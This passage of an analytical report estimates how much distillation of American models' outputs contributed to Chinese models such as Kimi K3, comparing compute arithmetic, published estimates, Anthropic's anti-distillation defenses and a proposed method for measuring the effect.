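For K3, assume between 20 and 40 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro and Meituan more than 35 trillion for LongCat 2.0, so the true number is more likely to be in the upper half of that range. The formula then gives

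6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (20 to 40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

or 4.2 to 8.4 times as many as for K2.

For methods, Moonshot's 2.5× is a reasonable upper value. The lower value is 1.5×, because the 2.5× is the company's own claim and part of it may come from data that other models wrote. The distillation factor covers only what K3 gained from American models beyond what K2 gained. It is 1× if both models benefited equally. The upper value of 5× assumes that K2 barely benefited and that K3 got nearly the largest gain that seems plausible from the experiments described earlier.

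The log-share method then gives these ranges:

| Cause | Assumed factor | Share of the gain over K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× to 8.4× | 36% to 84% |
| Methods | 1.5× to 2.5× | 10% to 39% |
| Added distillation | 1× to 5× | 0% to 47% |

Each share is lowest when its own factor is at the bottom of its range and the other two are at the top. Compute's 36%, for example, comes from

log 4.2 / (log 4.2 + log 2.5 + log 5) = 0.36

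Compute has the largest share in almost every combination. Distillation can have a larger share only if Moonshot trained on fewer than about 24 trillion tokens and the distillation factor was close to 5×. This result is fairly robust because it depends mostly on the number of active parameters, which anyone can check now that the weights are public.

### Why the ranges are so wide

Most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about distillation. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at middle values of 30 trillion tokens, 2× for methods and 2× for distillation.

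| Input varied | Compute's share | Methods' share | Distillation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, from 1× to 5× | 73% to 44% | 27% to 17% | 0% to 39% |
| Tokens, from 20 to 40 trillion | 51% to 61% | 25% to 20% | 25% to 20% |
| Methods, from 1.5× to 2.5× | 63% to 53% | 14% to 27% | 24% to 20% |

If Moonshot published its token count, the estimate of distillation's share would become only slightly more certain. An experiment that narrowed the distillation factor to between 2× and 3× would reduce the uncertainty much more.

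The calculation also leaves out K3's post-training, which was extensive. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine specialist models with RL, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. This doesn't count as distillation from American models because the teachers were Moonshot's own. During training and testing, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can safely run programs.

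The number of sandboxes allows a very rough estimate of the compute. Suppose that each sandbox held one attempt, and that generating a token and training on it took eight operations per active parameter. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be

(51.2 × 10⁶) × 50,000 × 8 × (104 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

or 11% of K3's pre-training on 30 trillion tokens. At 200,000 tokens per attempt it would be 46%. Some sandboxes served only for testing, and some RL needs no sandbox at all, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

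If post-training added 50% to K3's compute and only 5% to K2's, compute's share would rise to between 41% and 86%. Methods would account for 9% to 34% and distillation for 0% to 42%. Counting post-training shifts the ranges by a few points but hardly narrows them. It also makes compute and distillation harder to separate, since Claude's answers may have made the specialists' RL more productive.

The boundary between methods and distillation is just as unclear, because Moonshot's 2.5× includes better data. In the case with 30 trillion tokens, the full 2.5× for methods and no added distillation, methods account for 33%. If American models had written or cleaned some of that data, and this accounted for 1.5× of the 2.5×, methods would fall to 19% and distillation would rise from 0% to 15%, even though K3 would be the same model.

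A single set of shares would hide the uncertainty in this estimate. The middle values give 57% for compute and about 21% each for methods and distillation. But using 3× for distillation instead of 2× raises its share to 30%, and no published evidence favors one value over the other.

The assumed factors multiply to a total gain of between 6× and 105×. K3's measured improvement over K2 could rule out some combinations, but nobody knows how many ECI points a tenfold rise in effective compute is worth. Epoch AI gave K2 an ECI of 141 in late 2025, so K3 gained about 14.5 points, though the two scores come from different versions of the index. If a tenfold rise is worth 10 points, the total gain was 28×. The middle values for compute and methods account for 12.6× of that, which leaves 2.2× for distillation. If a tenfold rise is worth 15 points, the total gain was only 9×, which is less than the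 12.6× from compute and methods alone.

Even exact shares would explain only how Moonshot improved on K2, but most of the public argument is about how K3 came so close to American models. K3's size may be a large part of the answer. scaling01 cites a statement by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, which implies that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as K3. If so, K3's wins over Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks are weaker evidence that K3 is well designed.

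K3 scores higher on the ECI than GPT-5, which came out 11 months earlier, and K3's pre-training took between a fifth and two-fifths as many operations as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. On these rough figures, K3's training was at least 2.6 to 5.3 times as efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, as one of the estimates discussed earlier suggests, 11 months of general progress would improve efficiency 5.2 times. Moonshot's later start could then account for nearly all of the difference, even if K3 is no more efficient than American models released around the same time. But Moonshot gets the American part of that progress only through published methods, imitation or distillation, so how much distillation contributed remains open.

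### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and complained that it came without evidence. Some also pointed out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output, which may matter in court but doesn't affect how K3 got its capabilities.

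The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable 5's release on July 1 and K3's. His dates are questionable, because Axios reports that Fable 5 was released in June, and scaling01 counts 37 days between the two releases.

Even 37 days is too short for Fable 5 to have contributed much to K3's pre-training. Moonshot hasn't said how many chips it used, but on 10,000 of Nvidia's H800s, running at 35% of their 16-bit peak, pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would take about nine weeks, and post-training would come after that. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers for fine-tuning or grading in the last few weeks, when a fairly small amount of good data can make a visible difference.

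The argument from timing also doesn't rule out distillation from earlier models. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February, months before Fable 5 was released, and another 23 million between May and July. If Moonshot spread those 23 million evenly, it had made almost 10 million of them by the day Fable 5 came out. These went to older Claude models, which were still better than anything Moonshot had at the time. Xian's joke is a fair answer to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable 5 wholesale, but he didn't deny that K3 had learned from Claude.

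Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, considers K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". The calculation above supports him, since K3 has three times as many active parameters as K2 and distillation could not have added them. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, attributes the results to a small, talented team and its strong research on RL, model design and data. Days before K3's release, his firm had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. Patel also notes that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which would mean Moonshot's shortage of compute was less severe than it looked.

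Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, clearly explains some of K3's capability but nowhere near all of it. He also argues that Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little, which is a good reason not to infer a large effect from a large number of exchanges. He thinks K3 is closer to American models in post-training than in pre-training, as one would expect if Claude's outputs had helped, but a model from a lab that is good at RL would show the same pattern.

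He finds K3 less surprising than the headlines suggested, because its preliminary ECI lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 gained about 14.5 points over K2 in a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best American models. Its lag of five or six months is also within the four to 14 months that Epoch AI found for earlier Chinese models. If distilling Fable 5 had given Moonshot an exceptional boost, K3 should have landed above the trend line. But K3 could still have had a lot of help from Claude, because the models that define the trend may have had similar help.

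Moonshot needed a model nearly three times the size of K2 to stay on that line. Mowshowitz calls this a great move but expects it will be a while before Moonshot can repeat it. Another 4.2× to 8.4× increase in pre-training compute would take K3's successor to between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so Moonshot would have to find far more chips or get more of its next gain from better methods and distillation.

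## The published estimates compared

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that views on how much distillation helps Chinese developers differ widely and that people rarely justify theirs with numbers. That is still true of much of the debate. War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, credits distillation with letting young Chinese firms release near-frontier models quickly, but concedes that working out how much of China's progress it explains would be complex. A few people had published numerical estimates by the end of 2026. Some of these estimates cover only distillation, while others also include smuggled chips, rented chips or stolen ideas.

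### Judgments without a number

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She argues that distillation mostly supplies training data. It can shorten or replace some stages of training, but a lab still needs chips, algorithms and the rest of the training process. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including innovation by Chinese researchers and theft by other routes. An important algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence, and in 2023 an intruder accessed OpenAI's internal messages. She adds that public information doesn't show how large the effect of distillation is.

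Her view is compatible with distillation having a large effect. In the earlier example of a tenfold compute gap, a distillation factor of 3 had a share of 48%, slightly less than the developer's methods. Distillation wasn't the primary factor, but without it the model would have needed three times the compute.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) disagrees. In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), he writes that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months", but he doesn't say how much larger. He bases this on the fact that the lag has stayed steady and on China's shortage of chips and concentrated talent. He wants the government to help companies stop distillation.

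People who train models tend to be more skeptical. Lambert finds the benefit too uneven across skills to sum up in one figure. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), Beren Millidge attributes the real leaps in capability to RL and argues that distilled data mainly prepares a model for it. He also thinks that Chinese labs could get comparable data from Chinese experts, and that they distill because it is vastly cheaper and less trouble. If he is right, distillation's counterfactual contribution is mostly the money and time it saves. Both men have some stake in the matter, since Millidge says his company, Zyphra, also distills, and Lambert's institute used distillation for Olmo 3.

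### Numbers for distillation alone

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months.

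Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months on IFP's figures. The 6.5 months therefore equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These numbers fit together a little too well. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from the expected lag of 13 months leaves 6.5 months, which is also the lag that 80,000 Hours reports for Chinese models today. Distillation would then explain the whole difference, leaving no contribution from the Chinese developers' own methods or from ideas they took from American papers, unless better American methods happened to offset their effect.

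The result also depends heavily on the compute ratio. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a fivefold American compute advantage. The next table applies IFP's 3.25 months per doubling to different ratios and subtracts the actual lag of 6.5 months from each result.

| American compute advantage | Expected lag from compute alone | Left for distillation and everything else |
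|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 10× | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16× | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |

If the fivefold figure were right, compute alone would nearly account for the lag, and distillation could have a large effect only if something else was holding Chinese developers back. AI Futures Project's ratio compares countries, whose chips are spread over many companies and uses, while IFP's compares leading labs. Comparing labs is more relevant to how good the best models are, but it requires knowing how many chips each Chinese lab rents, which few of them disclose.

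Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Hindustan Times gives no method for it. If the gap is three to six months, his estimate would mean that distillation shortens it by a little under three to six months. Khan helped build the American export controls while working at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, so he has a professional interest in policies that preserve the American lead.

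His estimate and IFP's may not be independent, so they should not be counted as two separate estimates. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, an interview with Khan, describes his new think tank as affiliated with IFP. The two claims are also nearly the same, because if distillation has closed half of the gap that would otherwise exist, the gap doubles without it.

### Estimates that include other causes

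ChinaTalk's article on slowing down estimates how much Chinese labs gain by following close behind American ones, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, copied methods, theft, and datasets and RL tasks that become much cheaper a few months after American labs first buy them. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind today and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The difference of about seven months is IFP's 6.5 months plus an allowance for the other channels, which the article doesn't calculate separately.

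The article separately adds two months to the American lead because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American labs often keep their best models internal for months. The total of 13 to 14 months seems to exclude these two months. The article also follows Epoch AI in doubting that Chinese labs are simply more efficient. This doubt may be right on average, but it isn't a measurement of any Chinese lab's efficiency.

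tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, draw the line more widely still. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models, as well as distillation and espionage. They single out distillation because it may have a large influence and is relatively easy to do something about.

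These authors have a different interest from Anthropic's or Khan's. They want the United States to be able to slow AI development down, which looks safer the more China depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's article and 80,000 Hours make the same case. A high estimate for distillation therefore suits companies that want to protect their products, officials who favor export controls and people who want AI development to slow down, although these groups agree on little else.

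The largest number comes from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), which argues that the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it both closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. Anthropic describes today's lead as at least several months and calls such estimates uncertain. It doesn't divide the additional months between chip controls and distillation, and some would come from neither, since it also expects American labs to pull ahead by building far more data centers and using AI to speed up their own research. As with its traffic reports, Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends.

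Tom's Hardware's projection of a nine-month gap also combines the effects of compute and distillation, because it follows both a crackdown on rented chips and new defenses against distillation.

| Source | What would have to stop | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | Distillation | Gap of 3 to 6 months almost doubles | No method given |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | Distillation | 6.5 months, half of a 13-month lead | Compute ratio and R1 experiments |
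| Epoch AI | Distillation | Several-fold saving in compute, probably under 10× | R1 experiments, Olmo 3, OpenAI's mini models |
| Mahmood | Distillation | Lead "far larger" than 7 months | Steady lag, shortage of chips and talent |
| Toner | Distillation | No number, probably not the main factor | Public evidence |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Distillation | No number, very uneven across skills | Experience of training models |
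| Beren | Distillation | No number, RL matters more | Experience of training models |
| ChinaTalk | All forms of drafting | Lag of 6 to 7 months grows to 13 to 14 | IFP's estimate plus judgment |
| Tom's Hardware | Distillation and some chip rental | Lag of 3 to 6 months grows to 9 | No method given |
| Anthropic | Distillation and evasion of chip controls | Lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Forecast |

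### Converting months into compute

Epoch AI's figure is a multiple of compute and most of the others are in months. To compare them, an analyst needs to know how fast the leaders' effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of G each year, then a lead of m months is worth

G^(m/12)

times as much effective compute. None of the sources in the table has published the conversion that follows, and it is only rough.

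Epoch AI finds that the training compute of models developed outside China has grown about 4.8× a year, or 4.4× with a different setting for the fit. The eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues means efficiency grows about 3× a year, and the later estimate from benchmark scores was 6×. Multiplying these efficiency gains by compute growth, rounded to 5× a year, gives growth in effective compute of 15× to 30× a year. That is 2.0× to 2.3× in three months and 3.9× to 5.5× in six.

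| Estimate | Added months | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, distillation alone | just under 3 to 6 | 2.0× to 5.5× |
| IFP, distillation alone | 6.5 | 4.3× to 6.3× |
| ChinaTalk, all drafting | about 7 | 4.9× to 7.3× |
| Tom's Hardware, distillation and chips | 3 to 6 | 2.0× to 5.5× |
| Anthropic, distillation and chips, compared with a 7-month lag | 5 to 17 | 3× to 120× |

Khan's range is close to the 2× to 6× that seemed a reasonable reading of Epoch AI's evidence. A range of 2× to 6× is equivalent to between 2.4 and 7.9 months.

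This agreement is weak support for either estimate, because a rough guess would often have produced it. Suppose someone knew only that distillation doesn't make Chinese models worse and doesn't close a tenfold compute gap by itself. If they picked a number at random between 1× and 10×, evenly on a log scale, it would fall within Khan's range 44% of the time. The width of that range also comes from uncertainty about whether the lag is three months or six, and has little to do with distillation.

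IFP's estimate provides less additional evidence than it seems to, because it and Epoch AI's estimate both rely on the experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into much smaller models. If those experiments exaggerate how much a flagship model gains from distillation, both estimates are too high.

The growth rate is uncertain too. The efficiency estimate of 6× a year had a range of 1× to 50×, so effective compute could grow by 5× to 250× a year. A lag of three to six months could then mean a difference in effective compute of 1.5× to 16×. These figures also treat the lag as backward-looking, which scaling01 says is what people usually mean by the gap. If the lag is forward-looking and the trailing developers' effective compute grows only 10× a year, six months corresponds to a 3.2× difference.

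The conversion is more useful for checking whether estimates are consistent. A 24-month lead would require 225 to 900 times as much effective compute as China has. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its controls, so American methods would also have to be 20 to 80 times as efficient as Chinese ones. That could happen only if China largely stopped benefiting from American ideas or if AI greatly accelerated American research, which Anthropic expects. A 12-month lead is much easier to explain because it requires only 15 to 30 times as much effective compute.

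The same growth rates can be used to estimate the value of an ECI point, which was unknown in the Kimi K3 calculation. If the leaders gain 14 points a year while their effective compute grows 15× to 30×, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 9.5 to 12 points. K3's gain of 14.5 points over K2 then implies a total increase in effective compute of 16× to 34×. Dividing this by 12.6×, the combined middle estimate for compute and methods, leaves 1.3× to 2.7× for added distillation. This is within the assumed range of 1× to 5×, but errors in any of the other terms would change it.

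### What a steady lag shows

Mahmood treats the steady lag as the length of a cycle in which a Chinese lab collects answers from a newly released American model, trains on them and releases its own version a few months later. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes a similar pattern, in which Chinese equivalents follow new American models and features by roughly four to six months.

A stable difference in compute would produce a steady lag even if nobody distilled anything. Write R for the leaders' advantage in training compute over a Chinese developer at the same date, and let a and d again stand for the Chinese developer's relative efficiency and its gain from distillation. The lag in years is

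lag = (log R − log a − log d) / log G

The lag stays constant as long as the quantities on the right do. With IFP's numbers, it would stay at 13 months if d = 1 and at 6.5 months if d = 4. We therefore can't infer the size of d from the lag being steady, only from its length, and only if we know R, a and G.

Epoch AI favors this explanation, though only as a weak guess. It thinks the capability gap hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap hasn't. The available data can't confirm this. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, but the models trained with the most compute aren't always the best. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, for instance, were probably inefficient for their size. Reasoning models also changed efficiency suddenly, while labs were still working out how to build them. Mahmood's emphasis on China's chip shortage fits the compute explanation at least as well as it fits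 his own.

Under the formula, a several-fold gain from distillation would imply that Chinese methods are less efficient than American ones. With a tenfold compute gap and a seven-month lag, a and d multiply to only 1.4× to 2.1×. If distillation contributed 3×, a would be between 0.5 and 0.7, so American methods would be about 1.5 to 2.2 times as efficient as Chinese ones. The 3.3× contribution from Chinese methods in the earlier example came from comparing a Chinese model with an equally capable and usually older American one, so it included the whole field's progress between the two.

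Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months is also hard to reconcile with a fixed cycle, because Chinese labs took 14 months to surpass GPT-4 even though they could have collected its answers for most of that time. Mahmood avoids this problem by starting in early 2025, but that leaves him little more than a year of data and only a few models at the frontier. Even in that period, the lag more than doubled in late 2025. Such increases are normal between releases, but they make the pattern a poor basis for choosing between explanations.

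The two explanations make different predictions. If the compute gap doubled, for example from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag would stay the same under a fixed cycle but grow by 2.4 to 3.1 months under the formula. The timing of American releases offers a second test. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months but kept developing at the same speed, Chinese labs that depended on those models' answers would still need their usual few months after each release. Labs that relied on their own compute and methods would keep to their old schedule, so their equivalents would arrive about six months sooner relative to the American release, and perhaps before it.

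## What happens when access to US models is restricted

Outsiders can't run the ideal experiment described earlier, which would train the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. CNAS notes that they lack the base model, its training data and the distilled outputs, which are scattered across several American companies. For example, a lab can query GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and each company sees only the requests that reach its own servers.

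CNAS also cites Epoch AI's projection that the cost of the training runs will rise from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures may be too high for a Chinese model. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, pre-training Kimi K3 twice on 30 trillion tokens would cost roughly $45 million to $90 million, before any post-training. However, the missing data could not be bought at any price. Outsiders could take a published base model, such as DeepSeek-V3's, and repeat only the post-training. But the web text used to train V3 already contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so both versions would still have been trained partly on the output of American models.

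### What smaller experiments can show

Researchers can afford to run the experiment on small models. Hindustan Times cites a study in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. But like the R1 experiments, the study doesn't show how much a flagship model would gain from the same kind of training.

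Repeating the experiment at several sizes would be more informative. Suppose the distillation factor were 8× for models trained with 10²¹ operations, 5× at 10²² and 3× at 10²³. At 10²⁵, roughly Kimi K3's scale, it would be only 1.2× if it kept shrinking at that rate, but still 3× if it leveled off. A run at 10²³ operations costs perhaps $120,000 to $240,000 at the same chip prices, and one at 10²⁴ costs ten times as much, so a well-funded institute could get close enough to a flagship's scale to suggest which outcome is more likely.

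Small experiments can also include a third run that replaces the American teacher model with the best available substitute, to measure how much capability is still lost after developers adapt. But CNAS warns that the results may not carry over as methods change. For example, having an American model grade a 10,000-token solution probably has a different effect from having it grade a 10-million-token one.

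### Anthropic's defenses

In the autumn of 2026, American companies made their models much harder to distill, which came closer to a direct test of how restricting access affects Chinese models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

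This figure covers only the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards may have had much less effect on the extraction of Claude's final answers and its grading of other models' work. The significance of the reduction also depends on how much reasoning was being extracted before. Hindustan Times reports that an exploit found in August had given Chinese firms access to American models' reasoning. If the exploit had increased extraction tenfold, a 90% reduction would only return it to the earlier level. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the numbers come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the protections will last.

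Chinese labs could also turn to other American models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI'sGPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* relays a report from late October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's development who spoke to Reuters, the company had since begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If Claude had supplied half of the data a lab got from American models and the other half kept coming, a 90% cut in the data from Claude would reduce the total by only 45%.

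### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance banned distillation of all closed-weight models in 2023, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. AI Under Heaven says the company had distilled OpenAI's products before then. On August 6, 2026, The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* reported that Zhang Yiming had told the company's AI division, Seed, to sacrifice some short-term gains instead of distilling rival systems. Zhang's new rule covers every model from outside the company.

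ByteDance is therefore more useful as an example of a developer that has for years relied little on American models. The low score of its Doubao model in the similarity test described earlier is consistent with this.

Hindustan Times reports that Zhang acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind. According to World Journal's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾*, employees see the company's refusal to distill as one reason it trails other Chinese labs. They are in a good position to know, but they don't estimate how large the effect is. ByteDance also differs from its rivals in keeping nearly all its language models closed and in having other revenue that lets it tolerate weaker models for a while.

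### The delays and the nine-month forecast

The reports of a nine-month lag come from an estimate inside DeepSeek. SBS News' *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* relays a November 25 article in The Information, in which a source said the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months, from three to six, if American models became impossible to distill. No such block exists yet, so the figure is a forecast rather than a measurement of the current gap.

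The estimate also concerns distillation alone, although Tom's Hardware discusses it together with the chip restrictions. The additional three to six months match Saif Khan's estimate. DeepSeek's staff know how they use American outputs, so their view deserves some weight, but it was reported through a single anonymous source and no method has been published.

The newest Chinese models provide little evidence so far:

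| Model | Release | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September, updated October 17 | 81.1 on LiveBench before the update |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Second half of October | 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leader scored 65 |
| GLM-5.4 | Late November | Zhipu claims it matches models about three to four times its size |
| GLM-5.5 | Planned for November, then year-end | Not released by late November |
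| Kimi K4 | Possibly mid-2027 | Not released |

Moonshot claims Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one programming test, but *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the result.

News outlets disagree about why GLM-5.5 is late. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to advanced chips. But in the Reuters article that The Business Times carried, a person familiar with the matter attributes it partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person expects the new chip restrictions to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards explain part of the one- or two-month delay from November to the end of the year. That is the only reported delay to a particular model that anyone has linked to the safeguards,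 and nobody has said how much of it they caused.

### Other changes in the same months

On November 16, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s. Running at 35% of their 16-bit peak, that many chips would take more than two years to pre-train a model like Kimi K3.

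Data centers that were already providing such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses, so the rule probably had little to do with Zhipu's missed date in November. But the supply of chips may have shrunk earlier for other reasons. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

The chip rule could have as large an effect as the loss of distillation. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power. In DeepSeek's forecast, a complete block on distillation adds three to six months to the lag. So if Moonshot trails by nine months in mid-2027, the chip rule alone could be the reason.

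The gap may have been growing anyway. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying in January 2026, months before Anthropic's new defenses, that it might be "actually widening". American progress also seems to have accelerated in the autumn. If the best American models went from gaining 14 ECI points a year to 20, while Chinese models continued to gain 14, the gap would grow by half a point every month. Artificial Analysis also changed its index at about the same time, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models did worse.

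Labs can also keep using data they collected earlier. Suppose a lab has stored 100 billion tokens of American outputs and was adding 10 billion a month. If the restrictions cut its collection by 90%, it will have 103 billion tokens after three months instead of 130 billion, or 21% fewer. After a year, it will have 49% fewer. Because American models keep improving, the missing tokens would probably have been better than the stored ones, but the loss still builds up slowly.

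Models already in training in September could also use any data their developers had collected from US models by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the updated V4.1-Flash came out in October, and if the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, both were also distilled from a recent US model. They are therefore not evidence of what happens to a developer that has lost access.

### A better comparison

An analyst could compare developers that relied on American outputs and then lost them with developers that never relied on them. The comparison should use each group's rate of progress, because ByteDance was already behind some of its rivals:

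effect = (change in progress of reliant developers) − (change in progress of comparison developers)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes the effect of anything that slows both groups equally, such as a general chip shortage. But the chip rule won't affect them equally. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, so it could lose more than a company with its own data centers.

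To allow for this, the analyst can add a second comparison, between tasks that American models answer for ordinary customers and tasks that they refuse. A shortage of chips should slow progress on both, whereas the loss of American outputs should mostly affect the tasks that American models answer. In the following example, the numbers are invented and show the points gained in six months:

| Developers | Tasks | Before | After | Change |
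|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | Answered | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Reliant | Refused | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Comparison | Answered | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Comparison | Refused | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The reliant developers lost five points on the answered tasks after the restrictions. The comparison developers lost one point on those tasks without losing access to anything, so the estimated effect of the restrictions is four points, not the five that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. On refused tasks, the reliant developers lost two points and the comparison developers lost none, so two of the four points probably come from something else, such as the chip rule. That leaves two points for distillation.

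Suitable tasks would be hard to find. Attacks on software may not belong in the refused group, even though American developers block many such requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. Skills can also carry over between the groups, since a model that learns from Claude to repair software will probably get better at attacking it. The comparison would then underestimate the effect of distillation. It would be better to measure how often the American models on sale refuse each task than to group tasks by subject.

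ByteDance is an imperfect comparison because the 2023 policy still allowed it to learn from open-weight models, including Chinese ones whose developers had distilled Claude. If it did so until Zhang extended the ban, it lost this indirect help from American models at about the same time as its rivals lost direct access. The developers that relied on American models also haven't all lost the same amount of access, and only the American companies can estimate how much output each one still collects.

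Measurement error is a further problem. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 2.1 points on either side of its score. Finding out whether one developer has slowed down takes the scores of three successive models, A, B and C:

slowdown = (B − A) − (C − B) = 2B − A − C

If each score has an independent error of 2.1 points, the error in the estimated slowdown is √6 times as large, or about 5.1 points. A developer that gains 14 points a year gains only seven in six months, so its progress would have to slow by almost three-quarters before the change was clear from its scores alone. Averaging over four reliant developers would halve their error, but with ByteDance as the only comparison, the final estimate would still have an error of almost six points. Adding comparison developers, or testing all the models on a larger set of shared tasks, would help more than making the traffic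 figures more precise.

### What the results would mean

The best evidence would be a shortfall in the first generation of models that developers had trained entirely without new American outputs, measured against what the comparison predicts. Using the earlier conversion of 9.5 to 12 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, one could read it as follows:

| Shortfall | Distillation factor | Contribution |
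|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | Less than about 1.25× | Negligible |
| 1 to 3 points | About 1.25× to 2× | Small |
| 3 to 6 points | About 2× to 4× | Moderate |
| More than 6 points | More than about 4× | Large |

The boundaries are arbitrary, but they define in advance what would count as a large effect. Six points is about five months of American progress, so DeepSeek's forecast of three to six additional months would be a moderate or large effect.

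An estimate of zero with an error of six points would be consistent with every row, so it would not show that distillation contributes little. Showing that the contribution is negligible would require an error of less than one point. If labs had lost only half of their American model outputs, the shortfall would also be smaller than after a complete block.

Later models would show whether the loss is permanent. If the shortfall shrinks in the next generation, developers have found substitutes for the distilled data, and distillation mainly saved them time and money. If it grows, the lack of that data is holding back successive generations, as in the training cycle that CNAS describes.

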